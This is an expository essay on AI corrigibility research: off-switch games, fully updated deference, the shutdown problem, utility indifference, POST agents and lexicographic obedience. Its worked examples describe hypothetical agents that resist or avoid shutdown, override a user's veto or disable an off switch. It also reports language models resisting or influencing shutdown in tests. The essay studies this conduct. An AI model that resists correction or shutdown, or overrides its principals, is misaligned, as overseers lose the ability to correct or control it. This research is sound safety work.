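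In the harasser example, two assistants that follow the same rule and calculate correctly can treat Alice's veto differently because they start with different probabilities. Suppose Alice presses the wrong button 1% of the time, the hotel is worth 2 if the harasser doesn't work there and −1,000 if he does, and the true chance that he does is one in 10,000. An assistant with the correct probability will ask her, since the expected loss that asking prevents (0.99 × 0.1) is greater than the expected loss from a mistaken veto (0.01 × 2). If she vetoes the hotel and the assistant still has the final decision, its probability that he works there rises to about 1%, and it drops the hotel. An assistant that starts at one in a million won't ask. If she objects anyway, its probability rises only to about one in 10,000, so it attributes the veto to a slip and books the room.

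In Neth's example, Alice loses very little when the assistant doesn't ask. No hotel is worse than −10, so her average loss is 0.5 even if she never makes a mistake. If the assistant believed that a bad hotel would be a disaster for her, H would be larger and it would tolerate a much higher error rate from her. An agent with accurate probabilities therefore tends to act alone when it is very unlikely to do serious harm. Neth's objection is strongest when the agent has misjudged how serious the harm could be. In an example he borrows from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would approve, and thinks their answer might be misleading, it will go ahead without asking.

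Neth sees little reason to expect such cases to be rare, since people so often misreport what they want, and adds that a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic. Freedman and Gleave are more hopeful, because the agents in their examples that don't strictly defer mostly pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to do what the human rejected. That seems right for the game with 100 rounds, where the agent trusts the human's judgement and only wants to stay on. It is less reassuring when the agent thinks the human may have made a mistake. In Neth's example, an assistant that keeps the final decision would book the hotel its user had just vetoed.

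## When the true preferences are missing from the prior, or learning is complete

An assistant that books a hotel Alice vetoed because it thinks she made a mistake may still change its mind if she keeps objecting. Her objections won't help if its prior leaves out the reason for them, since conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, and they may not help if the prior describes her preferences wrongly. Even an assistant with a perfect prior has less to gain from asking as it learns her preferences, and eventually it has no reason to ask.

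### A sign error

The off-switch theorem assumes that the agent starts from a correct account of what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programming error makes that account wrong. In its example, a person recommends either a safe action or a risky one, and the system then chooses which to take. The risky action suits half of all people and is disastrous for the rest. One system in ten has a sign error in its code, so it assigns the disaster a high positive value.

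| | If the risky action suits the person | If it harms the person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as a faulty system calculates it | 2 | 54 |

A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The system is faulty and the action harms the person in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases, and these contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. The other cases contribute at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the average is −1.05 at best.

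Carey then adds an off switch. Once a system has started the risky action, the person can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. A faulty system expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order. Learning more about the person would not change this, because it calculates that shutting down is wrong for everybody and so can only treat the order as a mistake.

The faulty system is uncertain about the person but certain about its own code, and a little doubt about the code would make it stop. Suppose it assumes that 1% of orders are random. A shutdown order is then about 300 times more probable if shutting down is right than if it is wrong, and the system would obey if it assigned a probability above about 0.4% to a sign error.

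But someone has to think of the sign error first. Carey argues that to be safe in this way, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors.

The designers could instead hard-code the system to shut down when told to. The person can then always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system starts on the risky one. The utility is 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

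This works only if the system can't avoid the switch. Carey's next version adds a route to the risky action along which the person has no chance to order a shutdown. A faulty system knows that it would have to obey the order, so it takes that route, and the loss of 2.5 returns. He tries two ways of paying the system not to:

- **A large reward for shutting down:** faulty systems no longer avoid the switch, but working systems shut down too, so nobody gains anything.
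- **A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have earned:** the system stays near the switch if avoiding it costs a little. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the system can use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch.

Hard-coding therefore repairs the system's response to the order but not its reasons for preventing the order.

### Orders that no hypothesis can explain

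Designers probably leave things out more often than they get a sign wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated such omissions in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In each round, a noisily rational human orders one of ten actions, and a robot decides whether to obey. Each action has ten features (for booking a hotel, these might include price and distance from the conference), and its value to the human is a weighted sum of them. The robot sees the features, estimates the weights from the human's orders, and takes the action that its estimate ranks highest.

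If the robot has the right list of features and the human sometimes errs, it can do better than a robot that always obeys, because it learns to recognise her mistakes. When Milli and colleagues left features off the list, the robot obeyed less than it would have with the right list, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more and still eventually learned to do as well as possible.

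This happens because the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose Alice's assistant knows only the prices and distances of three hotels. One is cheap and close, one is expensive and far away, and the third is exactly halfway between them in both respects. No weights can make the middle hotel better than both others. If Alice orders the middle hotel because the harasser works at the cheap one, the assistant will not book it, however often she repeats the order.

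Each extra feature in the robot's model gives it more ways to explain an order. With only one feature, just two of the ten actions can be best, the ones with the most and the least of that feature, so the robot will never follow an order for any of the other eight. With at least nine features, each of the ten actions is best under some weights, barring coincidences. Irrelevant features therefore work like a catch-all hypothesis, because they let the robot explain orders it would otherwise reject.

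How the robot estimates the human's preference weights also matters. Milli and colleagues mostly used maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the past orders most probable and ignores the prior. A robot that does this will follow the first order it receives as long as some weights can explain it. A robot that averages over its posterior may refuse, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. The maximum-likelihood robot also behaves the same whatever noise it assumes in the human's choices, because the assumed noise changes only how strong the human's preferences seem, as with Alice's tea and coffee. Averaging over the posterior is optimal if the robot's model is right, but less robust than maximum likelihood if the model is wrong.

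Milli and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood robot's obedience to first orders to test for missing features:

1. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in their simulation.
2. For each of those orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever seen.
3. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts acting on its own estimate of the weights.
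4. If not, it concludes that features are probably missing and keeps obeying.

In their simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the full list did no worse. But the test can easily miss a gap. Nine features are enough to explain any single order among ten actions, so a robot that lacks only one of ten features will pass. Alice's assistant would also pass if the harasser didn't affect any of her first ten bookings.

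Carey points out another gap. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. During the trial period, the human orders the good action every time. The robot predicts her orders perfectly because it treats the two actions as one, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

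A robot could also treat an order it can't explain as a warning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect that when a person does something very unlikely under all of a robot's hypotheses, the robot will lose confidence and typically choose not to act. That is sensible if doing nothing is safe. But in the off-switch game, the robot could instead explain strange orders by raising its estimate of the human's error rate, which would give it less reason to defer to her.

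### How wide a prior can be

A designer could try to address missing hypotheses by including many more. Most early work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid can hold any of ten block types, including air.

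A program could not list these goals and divide the probability equally among them. Each would get less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in the usual 64-bit format, where the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

The AssistanceZero assistant instead uses a neural network that takes as input everything the two players have done so far and outputs a probability for each of the ten block types at each position, 11,000 numbers in all. The network's last step turns its scores into probabilities with an exponential formula that never gives exactly zero except by rounding, so in principle every possible arrangement of blocks has a probability above zero.

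The assistant can estimate each block separately instead of calculating the probability of a whole house, because the reward counts blocks one at a time. A correct placement earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so each decision depends only on whether a brick probably belongs there. Separate probabilities lose some information. If the walls are equally likely to be all brick or all stone, the network gives each block an even chance of being brick, which leaves out the fact that the blocks all match. It makes up for this by recalculating every position when the person places the first brick. This would be harder for preferences that don't divide so neatly into parts. For example, whether Alice wants a pool may depend on whether she is bringing her children.

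The assistant learned which houses are likely from a set of training houses, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on different houses. A simulated human had to place or break blocks 179 times with its help, compared with 245 times alone, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Sixteen real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also accepted correction. When it had built the walls too high and a person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

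This shows that an agent can hold and use a very wide prior. But all 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are finished arrangements of blocks. None represents a player's wish to build the roof herself or to have the assistant stop, so even a prior this wide can leave out what somebody wants.

An assistant that talks to people can add to its list of possible goals during the conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to propose goals in plain English, delete those that seem unlikely, and rank the rest. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The language model can propose a goal that was not on the list or restore one it has deleted, and conditioning can do neither. Conditioning also gives no rule for how much probability a new goal should take from the old ones,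 and the paper does not claim that its method is optimal or converges on the truth.

One test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates were certain to include the right answer, comparing them in pairs identified it every time. When the language model had to generate ten candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%. Missing candidates may not explain the whole drop, because a model that answered the questions directly got only 37%. Still, ranking hypotheses seems much easier than generating the right one.

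Robots that work alongside people face the same difficulty. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes the range of goals in many everyday settings as effectively unbounded. In its method, the robot infers a person's goals from what she says and does, and asks a question only when necessary. The robot plans by working through possible sequences of joint actions towards each plausible goal, and the number of sequences can become prohibitively large when the set of goals is open-ended.

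### Less to gain from each question

Even when the prior includes the true preferences, the assistant has less reason to ask as it learns, because the value of asking is the probability of harm times the average harm. For example, the room next door to Alice's conference is worth 10 to her if she cares about the walk and −6 if she cares about the price. The assistant starts with even odds between the two. Each time it learns of another occasion when she paid more to stay close to an event, the odds that she cares about the walk quadruple.

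| Past bookings that favour the walk | Probability that she cares about the price | Gain from asking instead of booking | The assistant asks if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.35 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.092 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 0.0059 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000057 | 0.00006% |

The last column assumes that asking Alice doesn't lower her utility. If each interruption lowers it by 0.01, the assistant stops asking after five such bookings, even if she never makes a mistake. Stopping is reasonable if the walk and the price are all that matter. But the table would be the same if the harasser worked at the hotel and the assistant's prior had left him out.

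Similarly, in Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot with the right features obeyed less often as it learned the weights, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty starts from this loss of interest in asking. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the objection with an AI that gives each of three possible goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a probability of one third. The AI begins to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It believes they know the right goal and would pursue it reasonably well themselves, so it concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

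Suppose the AI can achieve 100 under whichever of the three goals it pursues and 0 under the other two, and that the programmers would achieve 70 under the right goal without the AI.

| What the AI does | Result if U₂ is right | Result if U₃ is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switches to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Pursues a compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
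| Lets the programmers switch it off | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stays on, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Without the last row, the AI would let itself be switched off, even though the programmers are less capable than it is. The exception is when a good enough compromise exists. If the goals were paperclips and staples, for instance, it could fill half the universe with each. The last row removes its reason to defer. It would rather keep people from switching it off, learn what it needs from them, and then act on what it learned.

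A designer couldn't keep the AI deferring to people by making it believe that it can't learn the right goal. The AI defers only because it thinks people would behave differently depending on which goal is right, and so it can learn by watching them. If no observation could show which goal is right, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as though it had one fixed goal, as the travel assistant did when it treated the room as worth exactly 2.

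If the AI can foresee that it will eventually want to run things without interference, it has a reason to protect itself even before it finishes learning. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI with an uncertain goal will resist correction about as much as one that started with the goal it will eventually settle on.

We seem to lack an AI that expects to reach the wrong answer even after accounting for everything people tell it, including their belief that it will be wrong. Arbital compares such an AI to the man in Damascus, who knows that whichever city he chooses will probably be the wrong one. It suggests that decision theories that handle his case might help, but does not offer a working design.

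### Does the prior contain the truth?

Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The article describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips or staples and is unsure only about details such as the colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, kills them all and makes red paperclips.

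Russell answered that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He also questioned the option of staying on to learn. In the off-switch game, "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other, so an AI unsure whether people would allow this should propose it and let them veto it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with the AI continuing.

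Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when further information isn't worth the trouble of getting it, as Alice's assistant did after five bookings. He expects that, under any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the AI's average estimate of human values will still be far from the truth at that point, and that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

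Russell thought that a nearly correct prior might be good enough. Suppose it excludes the true utility function but includes one that differs by 0.1%. If people then get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the AI. But two utility functions can agree almost everywhere and still lead to very different results. For example, an assistant might value 999 out of 1,000 hotels exactly as Alice does and be wrong only about the one where the harasser works. If that hotel otherwise looks best, the assistant will choose it every time.

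Defenders of assistance games can extend Russell's first point. Suppose the right goal is U₂ or U₃. If the AI is correct that staying on will achieve 99 rather than 70, people are better off when it refuses to shut down. If it is wrong, it has made a factual mistake, and more capable systems should make fewer of those. On this view, the last row of the table describes a good outcome, and the real dangers are a bad prior and badly calibrated beliefs.

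Critics can accept all of this and still think the objection succeeds. They want an off switch because they doubt that anyone can write a prior that leads to the right values, even with unlimited data. If the prior is wrong, the 99 measures the result's value only by the AI's own goals, and making the AI more capable won't correct the error. More data won't help either if the AI misunderstands how people make mistakes, as with the coffee machine next to Alice's desk.

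The two sides largely agree about how an uncertain agent would behave, but disagree about whether one may assume a good prior when judging the design. The critics seem right that an off switch is meant for cases where the prior is wrong. Uncertainty makes an agent defer while it is still learning, but it doesn't protect against a prior that leads the agent to the wrong preferences.

How much this matters depends partly on how long learning takes. In the discussion of the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one participant accepts that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is more to learn, but does not find fully updated deference a compelling objection. If learning takes many years, designers will have time to inspect what a system has learned and correct its prior before it stops deferring to them. But an assistant can stop asking long before it has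 learned everything, as Alice's did.

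## Designs whose deference does not rest on the agent's probabilities about preferences

Alice's assistant stopped asking once it was confident about what she wanted, whether or not it was right. Some researchers therefore try to design agents that accept shutdown whatever they believe about people's preferences. These designs don't need a good prior over preferences, but most still depend on other probabilities.

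### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) acknowledges that some recent language models have resisted shutdown in tests.

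Suppose an agent expects a result worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does. It can leave the button alone or interfere with it.

| What the agent does | Chance that somebody presses the button | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 7 |
| Tries to prevent a press | 0.1 | 9.4 |
| Tries to cause a press | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Thornley proved three theorems about such cases. The first shows that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers one. This holds for some agents that don't maximise expected utility, as well as those that do. The main conditions are that the agent plans ahead, that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake.

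The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. If a press and no press were both worth exactly 10, the agent would have no reason to interfere, but even a slight improvement to either result would give it one.

The third theorem concerns patience. In the table, preventing a press gains the agent 2.4 units of utility. If the press is ten steps away and the agent multiplies utility by 0.99 for each step of delay, it would give up to about 2.2 units now for that gain. If it multiplies by 0.5, it would give up only about 0.002. An agent patient enough for long projects is therefore willing to give up more to protect itself.

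Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's preferences will take that evidence into account. Thorstad thinks an agent would have to be much worse than imperfectly aligned to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

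He may be right about most agents, but his reply is essentially the off-switch argument, which works only if the agent's prior lets the request count as strong evidence. It doesn't help if the prior leaves out the relevant danger, which is the case the designs below are meant to cover.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives a compensating amount of utility, equal to what it would have expected if nobody had. Let N(A) be the utility it expects from act A if nobody presses the button. Then

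EU(A) = P(press if A) × N(A) + P(no press if A) × N(A) = N(A)

The probability that somebody presses the button cancels out, so the agent ranks its acts exactly as it would if it were certain that nobody ever would, even if it knows that somebody will. It won't give up any expected utility to prevent a press, because a press doesn't lower its expected utility.

The agent also won't give up anything to prepare for a shutdown. Even if there is a 90% chance that Alice will switch her assistant off tomorrow, the assistant won't spend an hour writing notes for its replacement.

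| | Value if she leaves it on | Value if she switches it off | True expected value | Value the indifferent agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write notes | 99 | 50 | 54.9 | 99 |
| Don't write notes | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The indifferent assistant doesn't write the notes. It would also start a year-long project the day before she switched it off. An agent like this has no reason to keep the button working, and Carey showed that even a small benefit from taking the button apart is enough to make it do so. He mentions the alternative of giving the agent, after a press, the utility it would have expected from avoiding shutdown altogether. But if dismantling the button would bring 101 and leaving it alone brings 100, the agent gets 101 after a press and 100 without one, so it now has a reason to prefer a press.

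*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, gives conditions under which utility indifference makes an agent follow shutdown instructions and benefit its user. The human must be vigilant and must remain able to shut down the agent and any further agents it has built. This is a serious condition, since an agent that doesn't prepare for shutdown may build helpers that ignore the order. The agent's prior must also give every possible human instruction a probability above zero. The agent calculates its compensation from what it expects if nobody presses the button, and that expectation is undefined if the agent is certain that somebody will. So the design still requires regularity, but for instructions rather than preferences.

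### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, avoids the second theorem's conclusion in a different way. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer ten paperclips to five when both trajectories last a day, but it has no preference between a trajectory that lasts a day and one that lasts a year, however many paperclips each contains.

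He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. It can still lack a preference after one of the options improves. Someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream may still do so when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although she always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a single utility number can't represent this, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, whose numbers must differ.

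Thornley argues that outside training, agents choose between lotteries over how long they run. Resisting shutdown might give an agent a 1% chance of stopping after the first step and a 99% chance of stopping after the second, while allowing shutdown might give it a 99% chance of stopping after the first and a 1% chance of stopping after the second. Both options give both lengths some chance. He argues that a competent agent that chooses at random between long and short lives won't give up anything to change these chances, just as a customer who is happy to let a wheel choose her ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. He calls this neutrality, and it is his answer to the worry that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time.

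In one of his examples, the agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown uses up resources that would have made one.

| | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Chance of reaching step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, and allows it. The design is attractive because the agent allows shutdown even though its goal is terrible.

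With some further conditions, Thornley derives a complete rule. Let u_l(A) be the expected utility of act A given that the agent's life has length l. An ordinary agent maximises Σ P(l if A) × u_l(A), while a neutral agent maximises Σ w_l × u_l(A), where the weights w_l are the same for every act. The neutral agent can believe that resisting shutdown would keep it running, but it chooses as if its actions could not change when it stops.

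This improves on acting as if shutdown will never come. If training sets the weights at 0.9 for stopping tomorrow and 0.1 for carrying on, Alice's assistant scores writing the notes at 54.9 and not writing them at 10, so it writes them. But the weights come from training rather than evidence, so they stay the same even if Alice later becomes much less likely to switch it off.

### A length with probability zero

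Suppose the paperclip agent is certain that resisting will keep it running past the first step. Resisting then gives the shorter length zero probability, while allowing shutdown gives it a positive probability. Because the two options no longer give positive probability to the same lengths, the agent has no preference between them and chooses at random. This holds however many paperclips the agent would lose by resisting. If the agent had instead thought that resisting left a one-in-a-trillion chance of the shorter length, it would never have resisted.

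Thornley replies that competent agents won't have such zeros, and his reasons are the familiar arguments for regularity from learning and betting.

Regularity is easier to satisfy here than for darts or physical constants because lengths are whole numbers of steps. An agent can give every length a positive probability, for example by halving the probability with each step. A designer could also set a minimum probability of any size, since a neutral agent ignores how large the probability is. Still, software that is competent at nearly everything can contain a zero probability that rarely matters, perhaps created by rounding.

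The agent also has to estimate what would happen in cases it considers almost impossible, and these estimates count in full. Suppose both lengths have equal weight. The first plan yields 10 whichever length occurs. The second yields nothing if the agent stops after step 1 and 1,000 if it reaches step 2, but under this plan it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching step 2. The neutral agent adds 10 and 10 for the first plan, adds 0 and 1,000 for the second, and takes the second. An ordinary agent would value the second plan at a millionth and would take the first.

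### What neutrality costs

Thornley gives a milder example of the same recklessness. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can work, which earns $1 now and leaves a 99% chance of earning $100 more before shutdown. Or it can steal, which earns $2 now but leaves only a 1% chance of the $100. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing has one of $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more if shutdown comes before the $100 ($2 rather than $1) and more if it comes after ($102 rather than $101).

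He replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as bad in itself. That seems adequate for theft, but much less so for a first mistake that nobody can undo.

Neutral agents may also resist shutdown when surviving would be evidence that they are powerful. Suppose that if the agent resisted and was still running at step 2, it would conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at that step. With equal weights, resisting now scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley expects such cases to be uncommon. He adds that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt, which would probably fail.

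Managing the news is a related problem. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether the third step is worth $0 or $3 to the agent's user, and the first two steps are worth $2 in total. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if the toss goes well. The agent's survival to the third step then more often follows a good toss, which raises the average for long lives from $2.50 to about $3.33 in Thornley's example, even though the robot doesn't change what either result is worth. The average for short lives stays at $2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. So the design depends on such precommitments being expensive, or obvious enough for people to notice.

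Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, based on an example of Joyce's, in which a car owner reasons that he shouldn't pay $10 to protect his windshield because he would rather not have paid whether or not somebody smashes it. Thornley replies that the owner prefers paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no such preference between lives of different lengths. This shows that the agent isn't confused about its own preferences, but Thorstad is right that its users may well want it to run for longer. An agent that would spend resources to keep itself running whenever that was useful is also the kind of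 agent that resists shutdown, so some of this loss seems unavoidable.

The loss doesn't apply to every danger. A neutral robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road, because Thornley measures a trajectory's length by when the shutdown signal arrives, and being hit by a car doesn't change that time.

### Training for neutrality

The training method lowers an agent's reward each time it repeats a length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent's best strategy is then to choose lengths at random and do as well as possible within each. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports that this worked well for simple agents that collected coins in small grids.

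*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural-network agents and language models. Its online summary, *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, reports that the neural-network agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. Usefulness compares an agent's performance with the best possible for the length it chose, so it doesn't count what the agent lost by stopping early.

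They also put the language models in a new setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after | Llama, before training | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The result in the second row is impressive, but the one in the first falls well short of the theory, in which a neutral agent never gives up anything to influence shutdown. The trained Qwen model still did so with an average probability of 30%.

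### Putting obedience first

Utility indifference and POST both stop the agent from caring about shutdown. A designer can instead make it care about obedience more than anything else. *Absolutist AI* (2023) takes this approach on the grounds that the balance indifference needs is nearly impossible to achieve. Its agent would rather nobody pressed the shutdown button, but has absolute duties not to interfere with the button and to comply if someone presses it. The agent would still have a motive to look for loopholes, so designers would have to specify the duties precisely.

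Benavoli and colleagues explain why an ordinary utility function is poorly suited to shutdown orders. They assume that people's preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and vice versa, so utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that an agent with this utility function can comply both with orders to shut down and with orders to stay on only if the shutdown part depends on which order the human gave.

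The designer might add a bonus of 100 for complying. This is enough if the agent has one task worth at most 10, but eleven such tasks can be worth 110, and the agent would then disobey to finish them. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus also fails. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

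Their solution is lexicographic utility. The agent gives each option one score for compliance and another for the task, and compares task scores only when the compliance scores are equal. This gives up the Archimedean property, by which enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. They recommend specifying the compliance score by hand. An agent that learned it from records of people's choices could go wrong if the records didn't show which order was in force, because it would learn only whether people wanted shutdown in most cases.

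With this ranking, the agent's opinion of the human's judgement no longer affects whether it obeys. Even if Alice pressed the wrong button half the time, the agent would still shut down when told. But the proof assumes that the agent directly chooses whether it shuts down, so that each option guarantees either compliance or disobedience.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) also calls his design lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum of five separate values with large gaps between the weights. The example weights below meet his conditions if any side effect subtracts a full point.

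| Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 7 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, down to −1 if it changes | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent tells people is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if it keeps future options open, down to −1 if it doesn't | 3 |
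| The task | between −1 and 1 | 1 |

Waiting for approval instead of acting gains 2 × 7 = 14 points for deference. It can lose at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for impact and 2 for the task, or 13 in all. It loses nothing on the switch, because waiting leaves the switch alone. So the agent always waits. This is Nayebi's proof for a single round, and it holds whatever the agent believes about the human, because the top value depends on the agent's own move, not on its consequences.

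The agent therefore defers just as readily to an overseer who approves everything. Nayebi shows that such an agent can do harm on average, and his proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer refuses whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown. Another drawback is that the agent asks about trivial actions, as the household robot did before touching a cushion. If training gets the values slightly wrong, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error. With these weights, if the errors in the values and the planning total 0.01 points, that chance is at most about 2.3%.

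Because the weights are finite, an agent that loses 14 points by acting once without approval might make up the loss with better scores in later rounds, including better scores for deference. Nayebi rules this out by requiring the agent to care little about the future. Unless the designer also limits the rewards directly, his condition holds only if each round counts less than a third as much as the one before, even with the most favourable impact scores. Something ten rounds away then counts less than 1/59,000 as much as the same thing now. This is the conflict between patience and shutdown that Thornley's third theorem describes.

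### When a trillionth decides everything

True lexicographic priority has no such limit, but it has a worse problem once options carry risks. Suppose the assistant's top priority is to minimise the chance of blocking a later shutdown order from Alice. Every booking has a tiny chance of blocking one, perhaps by overloading the network that carries her messages.

| Option | Chance of blocking an order | Value to Alice |
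|---|---|---|
| Hotel next door | 3 in a trillion | 10 |
| Hotel across the city | 2 in a trillion | 2 |
| No hotel | 1 in a trillion | −20 |

The assistant books nothing, so Alice spends the night at the station. Her comfort could matter only if two options had exactly the same chance of blocking an order, which almost never happens when every chance is above zero. An assistant that gave all three options zero probability of blocking an order would book the room next door. Regularity protected Alice from the man who has been harassing her, but here it makes the assistant useless. And since nobody can measure the difference between chances of two and three in a trillion, the assistant's choice would usually depend on errors in the estimates.

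If the designer tells the assistant to treat chances that differ by less than one in a million as equal, the assistant's preferences can become circular. Suppose options A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million, and each is otherwise better for Alice than the one before. The assistant prefers B to A and C to B because it treats the risks in each pair as equal, but it prefers A to C because their risks differ by more than one in a million.

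Rounding every risk to the nearest millionth avoids circular preferences, since each option then has one fixed score. However, a risk of 0.49 in a million becomes zero and a risk of 0.51 in a million becomes one in a million, so a difference of 0.02 in a million can still outweigh everything Alice wants. Under either repair, ignored risks can also add up to a large one, as they can whenever an agent ignores small probabilities. Rounding would be harmful in a POST agent, because if the probability of a length rounds to zero, an agent that would have firmly refused to resist shutdown can end up choosing at random whether to resist.

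With a finite weight, the assistant chooses sensibly between the hotels. If blocking an order subtracts 1,000 points, an extra two-in-a-trillion chance of blocking one barely changes the score, and the assistant books the room next door. But it would also accept an extra 3% chance of blocking an order to gain the 30 points between that room and no hotel. The same trade-off arises in Nayebi's low-impact value, which depends on the agent's probabilities. When task scores run from −1 to 1, his proof requires the weight on impact to be more than twice the task's weight divided by the smallest possible impact penalty. If that penalty is one in a trillion, impact must weigh more than two trillion times as much as the task. With a smaller weight, the task can outweigh the smallest penalties.

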